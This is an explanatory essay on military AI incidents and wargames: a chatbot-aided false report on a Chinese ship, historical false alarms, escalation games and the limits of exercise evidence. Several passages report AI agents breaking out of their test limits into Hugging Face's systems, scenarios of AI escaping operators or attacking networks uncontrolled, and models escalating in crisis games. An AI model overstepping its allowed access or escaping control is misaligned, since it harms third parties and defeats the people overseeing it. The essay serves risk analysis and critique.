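Nobody boarded the ship, which could count as a success for human control, but the check came very late, and it is unclear whether it was routine or lucky. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a long Romanian version of CNN's article, adds that some veteran intelligence officials thought AI had put analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster. Several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough questioning. These complaints were general and may not describe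 the analyst in this case.

### How strong the evidence is

The account rests entirely on unnamed CNN sources. Four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said aircraft were in the air. A single source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", the two phrases that most headlines used.

The evidence for the preparations is therefore stronger than the evidence that war was close. CNN said only that any US operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked growing into an armed conflict. That is hard to dispute, but several things would still have had to go wrong after the boarding team set out for that to happen.

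An older case suggests what else could have happened. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying two ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited in the region for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. Saudi and Chinese inspectors, advised by American experts, found neither. The affair humiliated and angered China but led to no fighting. It also shows that American intelligence could be wrong about a Chinese cargo without a chatbot's involvement. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, and the Yinhe dispute moved slowly enough for diplomats to settle it.

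The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* later quoted a Defense Department official as saying that the department does not comment on "specific intelligence reports" or "alleged operational planning" and is committed to rigorous verification of intelligence. This statement neither confirms nor denies the story, and no later confirmation or denial on the record has come to light. The Air Force denied Hamilton's drone simulation almost at once, but the lack of a similar denial here may mean little, because officials with a policy of never discussing intelligence reports would give the same answer about a false story.

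CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so the chatbot's mistake is hard to diagnose. The chatbot may have invented an item that was not on the manifest, or misread a real one, such as a vacuum pump that could serve either a uranium enrichment plant or a food factory. Anyone searching the manifest could catch an invented item in a minute, but it would take an expert to assess an ambiguous item like the pump.

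CNN also could not learn whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. A former senior official told the network that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, the difference matters more for secrecy than for accuracy, because an analyst who typed signals intelligence into a public chatbot would also have leaked it.

TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says there is no information on which verification procedures the military used before the report reached the people preparing the operation. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials told CNN that there was no single standard for checking information from AI, and that different parts of the government used different systems under different rules.

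The scale of use makes this more pressing. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defense personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If only one prompt in a million put a serious falsehood into a formal report, a few dozen reports would be affected. One of CNN's sources said that AI "hallucinations", false output presented as fact, had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but did not say that any of these other cases had led to aircraft being launched.

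### How retellings added to the story

Other outlets repeated CNN's article within hours, and many of them made it slightly more dramatic. CNN's sources described a plan to board the ship. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* called this a near "attack", and TechRadar called it a "military invasion" of the vessel by the "US Army". TechRadar's headline also put "nuclear arms on board", although parts for a weapons program may be far from a weapon. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* opened by saying that the report had almost started World War III.

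Some outlets added plausible details that do not appear in the accounts closest to CNN's text. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* reported that the components were bound for Iran and called the military planes "warplanes", though planes supporting a boarding could also have been for surveillance or transport. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reported that the vessel continued on its commercial voyage, which is presumably true. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) placed the analyst in Special Operations Command Pacific, whereas the closer accounts say only that the intelligence came from that command.

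*How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, in The Indian Express, changes CNN's account in a way that affects who was at fault. In CNN's account, the chatbot itself drew on secret material in government holdings, so it was probably connected to a classified system. In The Indian Express' version, the analyst chose the secret and public material and fed it in, so the analyst might have left out something important, and the chatbot could have been any product. The Indian Express article also attributes the "entirely false" and "almost started a war" remarks to two different people, which makes the alarm look better supported than it was.

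In the reported events, the chatbot answered a question and a person decided what to do with the answer, so nothing was autonomous in the sense of the Pentagon's directive. The summary attached to *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China* (Bolt, 2026), on the conservative site Townhall, nevertheless presents the case as a lesson in the limits of "autonomous systems".

These embellishments are milder than what happened to Hamilton's drone story, where the central event never took place. If CNN's sources are right, the incident is serious even without the embellishments.

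### Exercise data on the warning screens (1979)

False reports of an attack can occur without AI. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defense command, NORAD, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The same picture appeared at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and at two Pentagon command centers.

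The missiles came from a test scenario written to help people prepare for a real attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditing agency, explained that the simulated attack data had entered the live warning system by mistake. NORAD had been testing software on equipment connected to that system because it had no separate place to do so.

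Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described the response in a 1980 report for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Officers at the command centers conferred and checked the satellites and radars that would have detected a real launch. These showed no missiles, and the alert ended after about six minutes. By then, about ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's emergency command plane, though he was not aboard.

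The human check worked because the officers had a second source of information that did not depend on the first. The sensors were working normally, but the computers that processed and displayed warnings were faulty. Another screen fed by the same computers would have shown the officers the same false attack. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship did something similar when they checked what the finished report was based on.

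They also had enough time to check. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so a six-minute check left most of the warning period unused. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in ten minutes, so the same check would have taken more than half the warning period. Laird's argument about machine speed is relevant here because a commander who responds faster has less time to find out that there was no attack.

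NORAD afterward set up a separate facility for testing software, which was sensible but addressed only one way that false data could reach the screens. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused new false warnings, and officers again had to confirm that there were no missiles.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft (2003)

The human check on US Army Patriot missile batteries failed twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, a battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it without hurting anyone.

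In the Tornado's case, the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) found that the faulty input was the Patriot's classification of the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's software compared the aircraft's flight path with general criteria for such missiles, which were so broad that a descending jet met them. The battery also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but got no reply. The investigators thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power.

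The crew had about a minute to decide. Their display showed the Tornado as an incoming missile. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct link to headquarters and could not easily see the wider air traffic. They fired in what they believed was self-defense. A person made the decision but had almost nothing to check the machine's classification against. The lack of a reply seemed to confirm that the target was hostile, though a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter would also have been silent.

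US Central Command concluded that in the second shootdown the operators had mistaken the Navy fighter for an Iraqi ballistic missile. In his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that Patriot crews had by then put their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When a missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The battery was still in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. By this account, a human order did cause the launch, but the officer may have meant only to prepare for one.

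The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software, an arrangement meant for heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Even if the software mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. The panel wanted operators to have more involvement and control. More human control might lead to more deaths in a barrage, when a crew has no time to study each target, but the crews in Iraq mostly had friendly aircraft overhead.

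### The school strike in Minab

Early in the 2026 war with Iran, an American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, and many critics quickly suspected AI. The suspicion had some basis. Lyngaas reported for CNN, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that AI tools including Anthropic's Claude were sifting data to flag possible targets, and that some Democrats in Congress wanted to know whether AI had contributed to errors. But the use of AI elsewhere in the campaign does not show that it chose the school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing who blamed human error. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had built the target coordinates from outdated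 Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. This explanation is the best supported, but it also relies on unnamed sources and does not establish whether anyone checked the target before the strike. Shanahan, quoted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. That criticism applies whether or not software handled the old data.

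### Rogue machines and supervised mistakes

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Sam Biddle, the Intercept reporter who covered the dispute over OpenAI's Pentagon contract, uses the Chinese ship incident to argue that talk of rogue AI draws attention away from the errors AI already makes under human supervision. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, CNN also contrasted the incident with technology executives' recent warnings about AI going out of control, and treated people acting on false information as the more immediate danger.

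The ship incident supports him in one important respect, because the usual remedies for a rogue system would not have helped. A kill switch is useless when nobody knows that anything is wrong, and requiring a person to approve each action would have changed little, since people already approved every action. An official who thinks of AI risk mainly as disobedience might conclude that this chatbot was safe because it did as it was told.

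Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), published months before CNN's report, describes a Wharton study in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The article also cites Princeton researchers who found that a popular chatbot's ordinary replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. An analyst who already suspected a ship might get an answer that strengthened the suspicion. Whether this happened with the Chinese ship is a guess, because the wording of the analyst's question is not public.

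Biddle's argument is weaker if it means that rogue AI is not worth preparing for. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond the limits of their test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not involve a military system, so it is weak evidence of how a weapon with tighter controls would behave.

Both kinds of failure are possible, and some safeguards work against both. If software logs its sources and actions, investigators can trace a false claim about a cargo as well as an intrusion. Limiting a system's access would keep a rogue agent out of other networks and might keep a chatbot from mixing secret intercepts with whatever it finds online. Requiring someone to confirm the facts independently before an irreversible step, such as an armed boarding, protects against an honest mistake and against a model that is deceiving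 its users.

The overlap is only partial, because training analysts to question a chatbot's answers will not contain an agent that copies itself across networks, and a physical shutdown switch will not help an officer who has been given a misleading report. Money and attention are limited, so Biddle's complaint about priorities still holds. The main exercises by RAND, the Stanford researchers and the Army tend to support it, since none centered on officers receiving a false report that a chatbot had helped to write.

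### The closest scenario for each incident

The Patriot shootdowns closely resemble the Stanford game in which an AI weapon kills Chinese fishermen. In both, a defensive system misjudges what is approaching, and the people in charge have little time or information to correct it. The game's designers chose Chinese victims so that the players would face a possible war. The Patriots killed allied and American airmen, which caused grief and led to an investigation but gave no government a reason to retaliate.

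The Hugging Face break-in is closest to RAND's Robot Insurgency, since software agents acted without authority and the victim did not know at first who was behind the attack. It was far less severe, as nobody died and a company could identify the agents as its own and stop them.

The false alert of 1979 matches none of the scenarios. RAND's and the Army's exercises begin with an attack that is real within the story, so a player who suggested a computer fault would be wrong. In 1979 that was the correct answer, and finding it was the officers' most important task. Minab has no match either, unless an investigation shows that AI helped choose the target.

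The incident with the Chinese ship most closely resembles a danger that Schneider and Lamparth warned about but did not test, in which officials act on bad advice from a language model. The match is inexact because the chatbot, unlike the models that escalated in crisis games, is not reported to have recommended any action. It gave false information, and people concluded on their own that they should board the ship.

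The case also fits poorly into the usual division between accidental and inadvertent escalation. A boarding would have been deliberate, not accidental. The officers must have known that China would object, so they were unlikely to cross a line without realizing it. They would have taken a known risk because of a false claim. An exercise could reproduce this fairly easily by giving players an ordinary-looking intelligence report with one false claim in it and recording how many asked where the claim came from before they sent the boarding team.

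## What the exercises share, where they differ and what can be inferred

The table compares the main exercises described so far, along with several studies that the press often groups with them.

| Exercise | Organizer | Military role | Type | Runs | What the AI does | Assumed, or arose in play | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that kills its operator (2023) | None | An officer told the story | Thought experiment | 0 | Attacks its operator | Assumed | Conference write-up, later corrected |
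| East Asian crisis (2020) | RAND | Not stated | Wargame | 1 | Advises China's commanders, runs some defenses | Escalation arose in play | Report |
| AI weapon near Taiwan (2024) | Stanford researchers | None in running it | Crisis game | 48 human teams, plus language models | Kills fishermen | AI failure assumed | Paper |
| Cold War-style nuclear crises (2026) | Payne, King's College London | None known | Game between language models | 21 | Plays both leaders | Escalation arose in play, apart from built-in accidents | Paper |
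| Red and Blue border dispute (2026) | League and Dawson | None known | Game between language models | A few per version | Plays both governments | Escalation arose in play | Article |
| Platform near Svalbard (2025) | George Mason University | NATO officers played | Wargame with a model as opponent | 1 | Plays Russia | Factual errors arose in play | Article |
| Robot Insurgency (2025) | RAND | A few officers played | Tabletop | 4 | Attacks networks with nobody in control | Assumed | Report |
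| Cyber Surprise (2025) | RAND | Not stated | Tabletop | 6 | May have escaped its Chinese operators | Attacks assumed, players chose the response | Newsletter article |
| AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 (2026) | US Army | Host | Tabletop | 1 | Attacks networks as the enemy intends | Attack assumed, no AI failure | Press release, interviews |
| Threatcasting | Army Cyber Institute, Arizona State University | Co-organizer | Written scenarios | Several groups per workshop | Varies | Assumed | Reports, graphic novels |
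| AI companies' threat exercises (2025 contracts) | Pentagon and four companies | Client | Unclear | None known | Unknown | Unknown | Redacted contracts |

### Written failures and unplanned escalation

In Robot Insurgency and the Stanford game, the organizers wrote the AI's attack into the scenario, and the players chose only what to do afterward. Exercises like these provide evidence about how officials respond, but not about how often such an attack would happen.

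RAND's 2020 game and the games between language models started from a tense situation and let the players make it worse. Nobody scripted the sinking of the Chinese submarine. Such escalation shows at least one route from a plausible crisis to a war, through steps that seemed sensible to the players who took them. The designers still influenced the route by choosing the forces, the available moves and sometimes the aims, as when League and Dawson gave Red an objective.

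The enemy's software in the Army's exercise did what its owners wanted, so no AI failed. The exercise belongs in a count of "exercises in which AI went wrong" only if that count includes effective enemy weapons.

Real AI systems made decisions only in the games that used language models as players, and those models acted as heads of state or advisers, a very different job from identifying targets. In the rest, a person, a rule or a written briefing stood in for the machine. The table therefore contains almost nothing about how often an autonomous weapon would misidentify a target.

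The exercises are also less independent than their number suggests. RAND organized three of them. Schneider worked on both the Stanford game and the 2024 study of escalating models, and League and Dawson had read that study before they designed their own. If several exercises point to the same danger, one reason may be that a fairly small group of people has been thinking about it together.

### The chance of the scenario and the chance of escalation

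The risk of a war starting in one particular way is the product of two probabilities:

P(war by this route) = P(scenario) × P(escalation | scenario)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the chance that the crisis escalates once it has begun. Most of the exercises address only that term, because their organizers make the scenario happen.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a crisis caused by a faulty AI weapon has a 50 percent chance of growing into a war. Informed people might put the chance of such a crisis over the next decade between 0.1 and 10 percent. The risk of war by this route is then between 0.05 and 5 percent.

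The high estimate is 100 times the low one, entirely because of uncertainty about whether the crisis will happen. More exercises would hardly narrow the range. If further runs raised the chance of escalation from 50 to 60 percent, the range would become 0.06 to 6 percent. A headline that half of AI crises end in war would report the 50 percent but omit the likelihood of a crisis, which matters more.

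To narrow the range, researchers would need tests of actual systems, their error rates in service, and records of near misses such as the chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship. Games between language models could help a little if a government planned to give a similar model a similar job.

Adding detail to a scenario also makes it less likely. An AI weapon killing fishermen beside an American carrier near Taiwan is much less likely than some autonomous weapon somewhere killing foreign civilians. A low probability for the detailed scenario is therefore no reason to dismiss the broader danger. If there were 20 separate routes to war, each with a risk of 0.05 percent, the total risk would be about 1 percent.

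An exercise can be worth holding even when nobody knows how likely its scenario is. If practice and a reliable hotline reduced the chance of escalation from 50 to 25 percent, they would halve the overall risk, whether it started at 0.05 percent or 5 percent. It is harder to decide how much to spend on the hotline, because halving a 5 percent risk is worth far more than halving a 0.05 percent risk.

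### What four runs can show

Exercises don't even measure the chance of escalation very well. Suppose four independent groups play the same exercise and all four escalate. (This result is also invented. RAND did not score its four Robot Insurgency runs this way.) If the true rate of escalation in such games is *p*, the chance of this result is *p*⁴, which is less than 1 percent if *p* is 30 percent and about 24 percent if *p* is 70 percent.

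Statisticians often report a one-sided 95 percent lower bound, which here is the rate at which four out of four would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. Solving *p*⁴ = 0.05 gives 0.05 to the power 1/4, or about 47 percent. So four escalations out of four are compatible with a game that nearly always ends in escalation and with one that does so about half the time. The bound depends heavily on the number of runs:

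| Independent runs, all ending in escalation | Lower bound on the in-game rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 48 | 94% |

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the players are a random sample of the people the organizers want to learn about. The four runs don't meet those conditions. RAND invited people through its own contacts and through other invitees, so players in different groups may have had similar training and opinions. Every group also received nearly the same briefing and the same suggested courses of action. If one sentence in the briefing made a military response look natural, it would have pushed all four groups the same way. If the script alone determined the result, four runs would contain no more information than one, and the lower bound would fall to 5 percent.

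When organizers change the scenario between runs, the runs no longer measure the same thing. Even a perfect sample would show only how often people escalate in that game, which may differ from how often they would in a real crisis.

Goldblum and Reddie think many of these problems can be fixed (*Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, 2023). They distinguish games for teaching, exploring a problem and analysis, and argue that people often mistake exploratory games for analytical ones. They write that a game played once represents "a" potential future, not the most likely one. An analytical game needs many runs, a control version without the feature under study, and random assignment of players to the two versions.

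Goldblum and Reddie helped build such a game, called SIGNAL, to study low-yield nuclear weapons, which produce smaller explosions than most nuclear weapons. The researchers could add or remove a weapon by changing the cards players received. They found some support for the theory that having low-yield weapons makes nuclear use more likely. They also published the manual so others could repeat the work or change the design.

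Of the exercises in the table that had human players, only Stanford's comes close to this standard. But every team had the AI weapon, so the study can't show whether AI made escalation more likely than an ordinary weapon would have. League and Dawson write that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed lacked either sufficient controls or a test of statistical significance.

### What games can find that analysis cannot

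The experts define wargames differently, and their definitions exclude different AI exercises. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) uses the definition from Peter Perla's 1990 book, which requires players on opposing sides and so excludes Robot Insurgency and the Army's exercise. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) argues that political scientists can use games to study rare events that are hard to observe. Its definition requires human players, which would exclude Payne's games between language models.

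The best-known argument for including an opponent comes from the Nobel Prize-winning economist Thomas Schelling. In a 1987 essay, which Conversable Economist (2020) quotes, he observed that nobody can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". A planner working alone can think carefully and still overlook a move, and more thinking of the same kind may not reveal it, but an opponent with a different aim may make that move.

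The one-ship blockade in RAND's 2020 game was such a moment. An analyst listing Chinese options would probably have left it out because it looked so pointless, and would then have missed the question it raised about how to read a signal from a government that is following a machine's advice.

Tabletop exercises lack an opponent, but people from different agencies can still surprise each other. The gaps that the Robot Insurgency players found don't depend on how likely the attack is or on whether the players were typical. A group can discover in a single run, for example, that nobody has the authority to disconnect a data center.

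It is harder to establish whether players behave as they would in a real crisis. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues call this ecological validity and think games have more of it than surveys do, because players are absorbed in the story, often have relevant experience, argue with each other and face the consequences of their choices. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, agrees that these are advantages but doubts they are enough. Nobody in a game is responsible for the deaths of millions, so it is a leap to assume that players would think the same way under the stress of that responsibility. Results from one scenario may also not apply to another, and it is hard to find someone who can think like the adversary.

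According to Tecott, Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise designers to aim for realism, not prediction, and she thinks this understates what their method can do. In her view, if researchers repeat a well-designed experiment and find that one factor makes players escalate more, they should revise their estimate of what that factor would do in a real crisis. Tecott seems right about repeated experiments, but the more cautious advice applies to most of the exercises in the table, because they were run only once or a few times and there is nothing to compare them with.

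Wong and Heath (2021), in *Is the Department of Defense Making Enough Progress in Wargaming?*, also warn of "negative learning", in which a game strengthens a player's false belief. For example, an officer who watches a scripted AI behave perfectly for two days may leave with more confidence in AI than testing would justify. Yuna Wong, who led RAND's 2020 game, and Garrett Heath, a retired Army colonel who ran the Joint Staff's gaming division, report that little or no empirical research shows that wargames improve learning or creative thinking.

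### The Naval War College and the war with Japan

Without such research, people who defend wargames usually point to history. They most often cite the Naval War College in Rhode Island, where officers between the world wars repeatedly played out a war against Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in World War II, told students there in 1960 that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". *War Games* (2013), a post on the blog Navy Matters, gives a longer version of the quotation that makes an exception for kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships.

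Nimitz also said that many people had played the war in many different ways, which weakens the claim that the games predicted it. If 100 games end in 100 different ways, one of them will probably resemble the real war, but nobody can say beforehand which one. The games did make players familiar with a wide range of possible events. The kamikaze exception fits Schelling's argument uncomfortably, because playing against an opponent helps only if somebody in the room can think of the tactic. American officers played the Japanese side, and apparently none of them imagined kamikaze attacks.

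An essay from the Hoover Institution calls the popular account of these games a myth, at least in its simple form. The regular Navy often ignored or dismissed the college's games. Their influence came mostly through the students, many of whom first thought seriously about aircraft and submarines while playing and later ran the Navy. The games also cast doubt on traditional assumptions about a Pacific campaign and pushed the Navy toward aircraft carriers and amphibious forces. In the essay's account, the games helped because officers played many of them over two decades and could test the rules and assumptions for themselves. A half-day meeting with technology executives offers little opportunity for such repetition or testing.

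### Vietnam in the Pentagon basement

The SIGMA games of 1962 to 1967 have a stronger claim to foresight. The players included national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, recount that the same warning kept emerging from the games even when the scenario, rules and players changed: bombing North Vietnam would not defeat it, and the United States would be drawn into a long and costly war. In the 1962 game, the team playing the communist side said that "our objective was to win even though it might take years".

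This forecast concerned the conditional part of the formula, since it was about what would follow from a particular American policy. The Hoover Institution makes the bolder claim that the games correctly predicted the dates on which the United States would begin its bombing campaign and land Marines at Da Nang. That is less impressive than it sounds. Ford's CIA history, *The US Decision to Go Big*, describes how senior officials were already deeply involved in planning for action against North Vietnam. Some of them also played in the games, so they had a good chance of guessing roughly when the bombing would start.

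The warning about bombing is better evidence, because many of the officials wanted the opposite answer. But it had little effect. CIA director John McCone and Under Secretary of State George Ball lost confidence in bombing, and in 1964 Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why they were considering air attacks when a recent wargame had shown that they didn't work. But LeMay, Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the games were biased or useless, and LeMay's side complained that the games gave airpower too little weight. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson.

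The complaint about airpower had some basis. According to the catalogue entry for the *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the game used free adjudication, meaning that umpires judged the outcome of each move without fixed rules. Someone in the control group therefore had to decide how much damage North Vietnam could absorb, and a different umpire might have decided otherwise. A believer in bombing had grounds to reject any single game, but would have found it harder to explain why the result kept recurring with other players and rules.

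People remember SIGMA partly because it turned out to be right, and games that missed are easier to forget. RAND's *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) is one of the rarer deliberate checks. It compared six games from 1962, in which players built up American and Soviet forces over ten years, with the forces the two countries actually built. Some results diverged from reality, mainly because of unforeseen changes in policy and technology. The games were meant for orientation, not forecasting, but their misses are a bad sign for exercises that try to look ten years ahead in AI.

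### Millennium Challenge 2002

SIGMA's critics disputed the results after the games had ended, whereas the organizers of Millennium Challenge 2002 changed the result during play. The exercise took place in July and August 2002. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted. More than 13,500 service members at 25 locations took part in a mix of live maneuvers and computer simulation. The command wanted to assess a new way of fighting called "rapid decisive operations".

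Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy force, called Red. Before the exercise, General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told reporters that "this is free play" and that Red could win, according to press reports in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). Red attacked the American fleet from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated a simulated Navy battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

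Van Riper described what followed in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a report dated 12 August 2002. A retired Navy officer with 30 years of experience in surface warfare had judged how many ships the attack destroyed, but the exercise's control group lowered the count to four, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the control group had based its figures on the fewest ships the American (Blue) side needed to continue the exercise.

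Red also could not start significant attacks between nine at night and nine in the morning, because Blue didn't have enough staff for a full night shift. The control group revised the night rules twice in two days, and the last version let Blue start fights at night while Red could only defend itself. The control group also rejected Red's requests to have terrorists shoot down American transport and refueling aircraft. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders for the Red force directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, so Van Riper no longer controlled his own side.

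This is the account of one angry participant, but he did correct for an error that had helped him. After a later check found that the simulation had wrongly stopped Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, he removed one cruiser from the list of losses in his report. Joint Forces Command also acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained free play to deliver an American win, according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*.

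Restoring the ships so that crews could practice a landing was sensible. Thousands of people were in the field, live events were scheduled, and sending everyone home after ten minutes would have wasted a $250 million exercise. The problem was treating what happened afterward as evidence that the new way of fighting worked, since the enemy was no longer free to defeat it. Van Riper gave narrower and more useful advice by going through the restrictions one at a time and writing how far each limited what anyone could conclude.

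An AI exercise could go wrong in the same way. If a simulated defensive agent disconnected half the Army's network in the first hour, the organizers might reset it so the executives could discuss the rest of the scenario. A press release could then truthfully report that the participants completed the exercise, without mentioning the reset.

### Sponsors, secrecy and selective release

A sponsor can influence a game's result without changing it mid-game. Weuve and colleagues call a game "healthy" if it meets its objectives, and accept that one objective may be to win support for a military doctrine. Such a game could be healthy by this definition and still mislead an outsider who took it for a fair test. Goldblum and Reddie worry that, in the worst case, umpires could steer a game toward the result a sponsor wants in order to justify a program. Tecott adds that umpires work under time pressure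 and out of view, and sometimes push a game in a direction they prefer without admitting it.

Sponsors can have an interest in making AI look either useful or dangerous. A company that sells defensive software gains from a scenario in which people react too slowly. A service that wants to buy autonomous weapons has a reason to publicize the games in which those weapons worked. Donors who fund work on extreme risks may be more interested in an exercise about rogue agents than in one about a spreadsheet error. Researchers also benefit from dramatic results, since a paper in which chatbots fire nuclear weapons attracts more readers than one in which they negotiate.

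None of this proves that a particular result is wrong. The Joint Staff ran the SIGMA games, and the results contradicted what several of the most powerful players believed. A separate State Department study in 1964, which included a wargame, also warned against escalation in Vietnam. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Walt Rostow, who later became President Johnson's national security adviser, ordered that study. Its findings contradicted his views, and he did not follow its warning.

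Selective release can distort how often exercises appear to end badly, even if every exercise is run honestly. Suppose that military and research organizations hold 40 exercises on AI, and 10 of them end badly. If they publish 8 of the bad ones and 6 of the others, 57 percent of the published exercises end badly, compared with 25 percent of all exercises. If they instead withhold embarrassing results and publish 2 of the bad ones and 18 of the others, the published share is 10 percent. A reader who sees only the published exercises can't tell which kind of selection took place.

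The US military runs many exercises that the public doesn't see. Wong and Heath wrote in 2021 that the Joint Staff's gaming division could run about three dozen tabletop exercises a year and that the Naval War College ran at least 50 games. Most have nothing to do with AI, but the public cases are still a small and unrepresentative share of the military's exercises.

Secrecy can hide bad news for decades. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive requested Van Riper's report in 2013. Five agencies reviewed it, and the Pentagon released part of it in 2024, 22 years after the exercise. Van Riper had complained to Army Times in 2002, so the public knew he considered the game rigged but had not seen the list of ships or the wording of the rules. The head of the 1964 Vietnam study could not reveal many of its details until the government declassified them about two decades later. Secrecy may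 also hide good news, such as a game in which a classified defense worked well.

Even people inside the Pentagon have trouble finding out what earlier games showed. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), an audit for Congress of the department's wargaming, found that offices stored their results in systems that did not share data. It also found that the department had not assessed the risks of relying on outside organizations to run its games. The department agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations, but seven were still open in GAO's latest update. Wong and Heath found that entries in the Pentagon's central repository often lacked basic information about a game's design, scenario and lessons. The designers of a future AI exercise may therefore repeat an old mistake because they couldn't find the earlier report.

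### Five questions to ask about a new report

1. Did anybody play, and did anyone play the other side? A report that the military "simulated" an AI attack doesn't settle either point. Only an exercise with an opponent can test how two sides would react to each other.

2. Which events did the organizers write, and which did the players or the software choose? An AI failure in the opening briefing is a premise. An accident that the rules impose halfway through is a premise too, even if it appears in the results as a percentage.

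3. How many times did they run it, and what did they compare it with? One run can uncover a missing authority or a question nobody had asked. A claim that AI makes escalation more likely needs many runs, some of them without the AI, and a percentage means little unless the report also gives the number of games.

4. Who paid, who played, and who decided the outcomes? A sponsor with something to sell is a reason to look for the rules and the players' reasoning, though not a reason to reject the result. It also helps to know whether the organizers reset anything during play and what they concluded from the part that followed.

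5. What has the organizer published, and does it say anything about how likely the scenario is? A full report with the script and rules lets a reader check the other four answers, whereas a press release or a conference remark usually doesn't. If the report gives only the chance of escalation once the crisis has started, the reader still has to find the chance of the crisis somewhere else.
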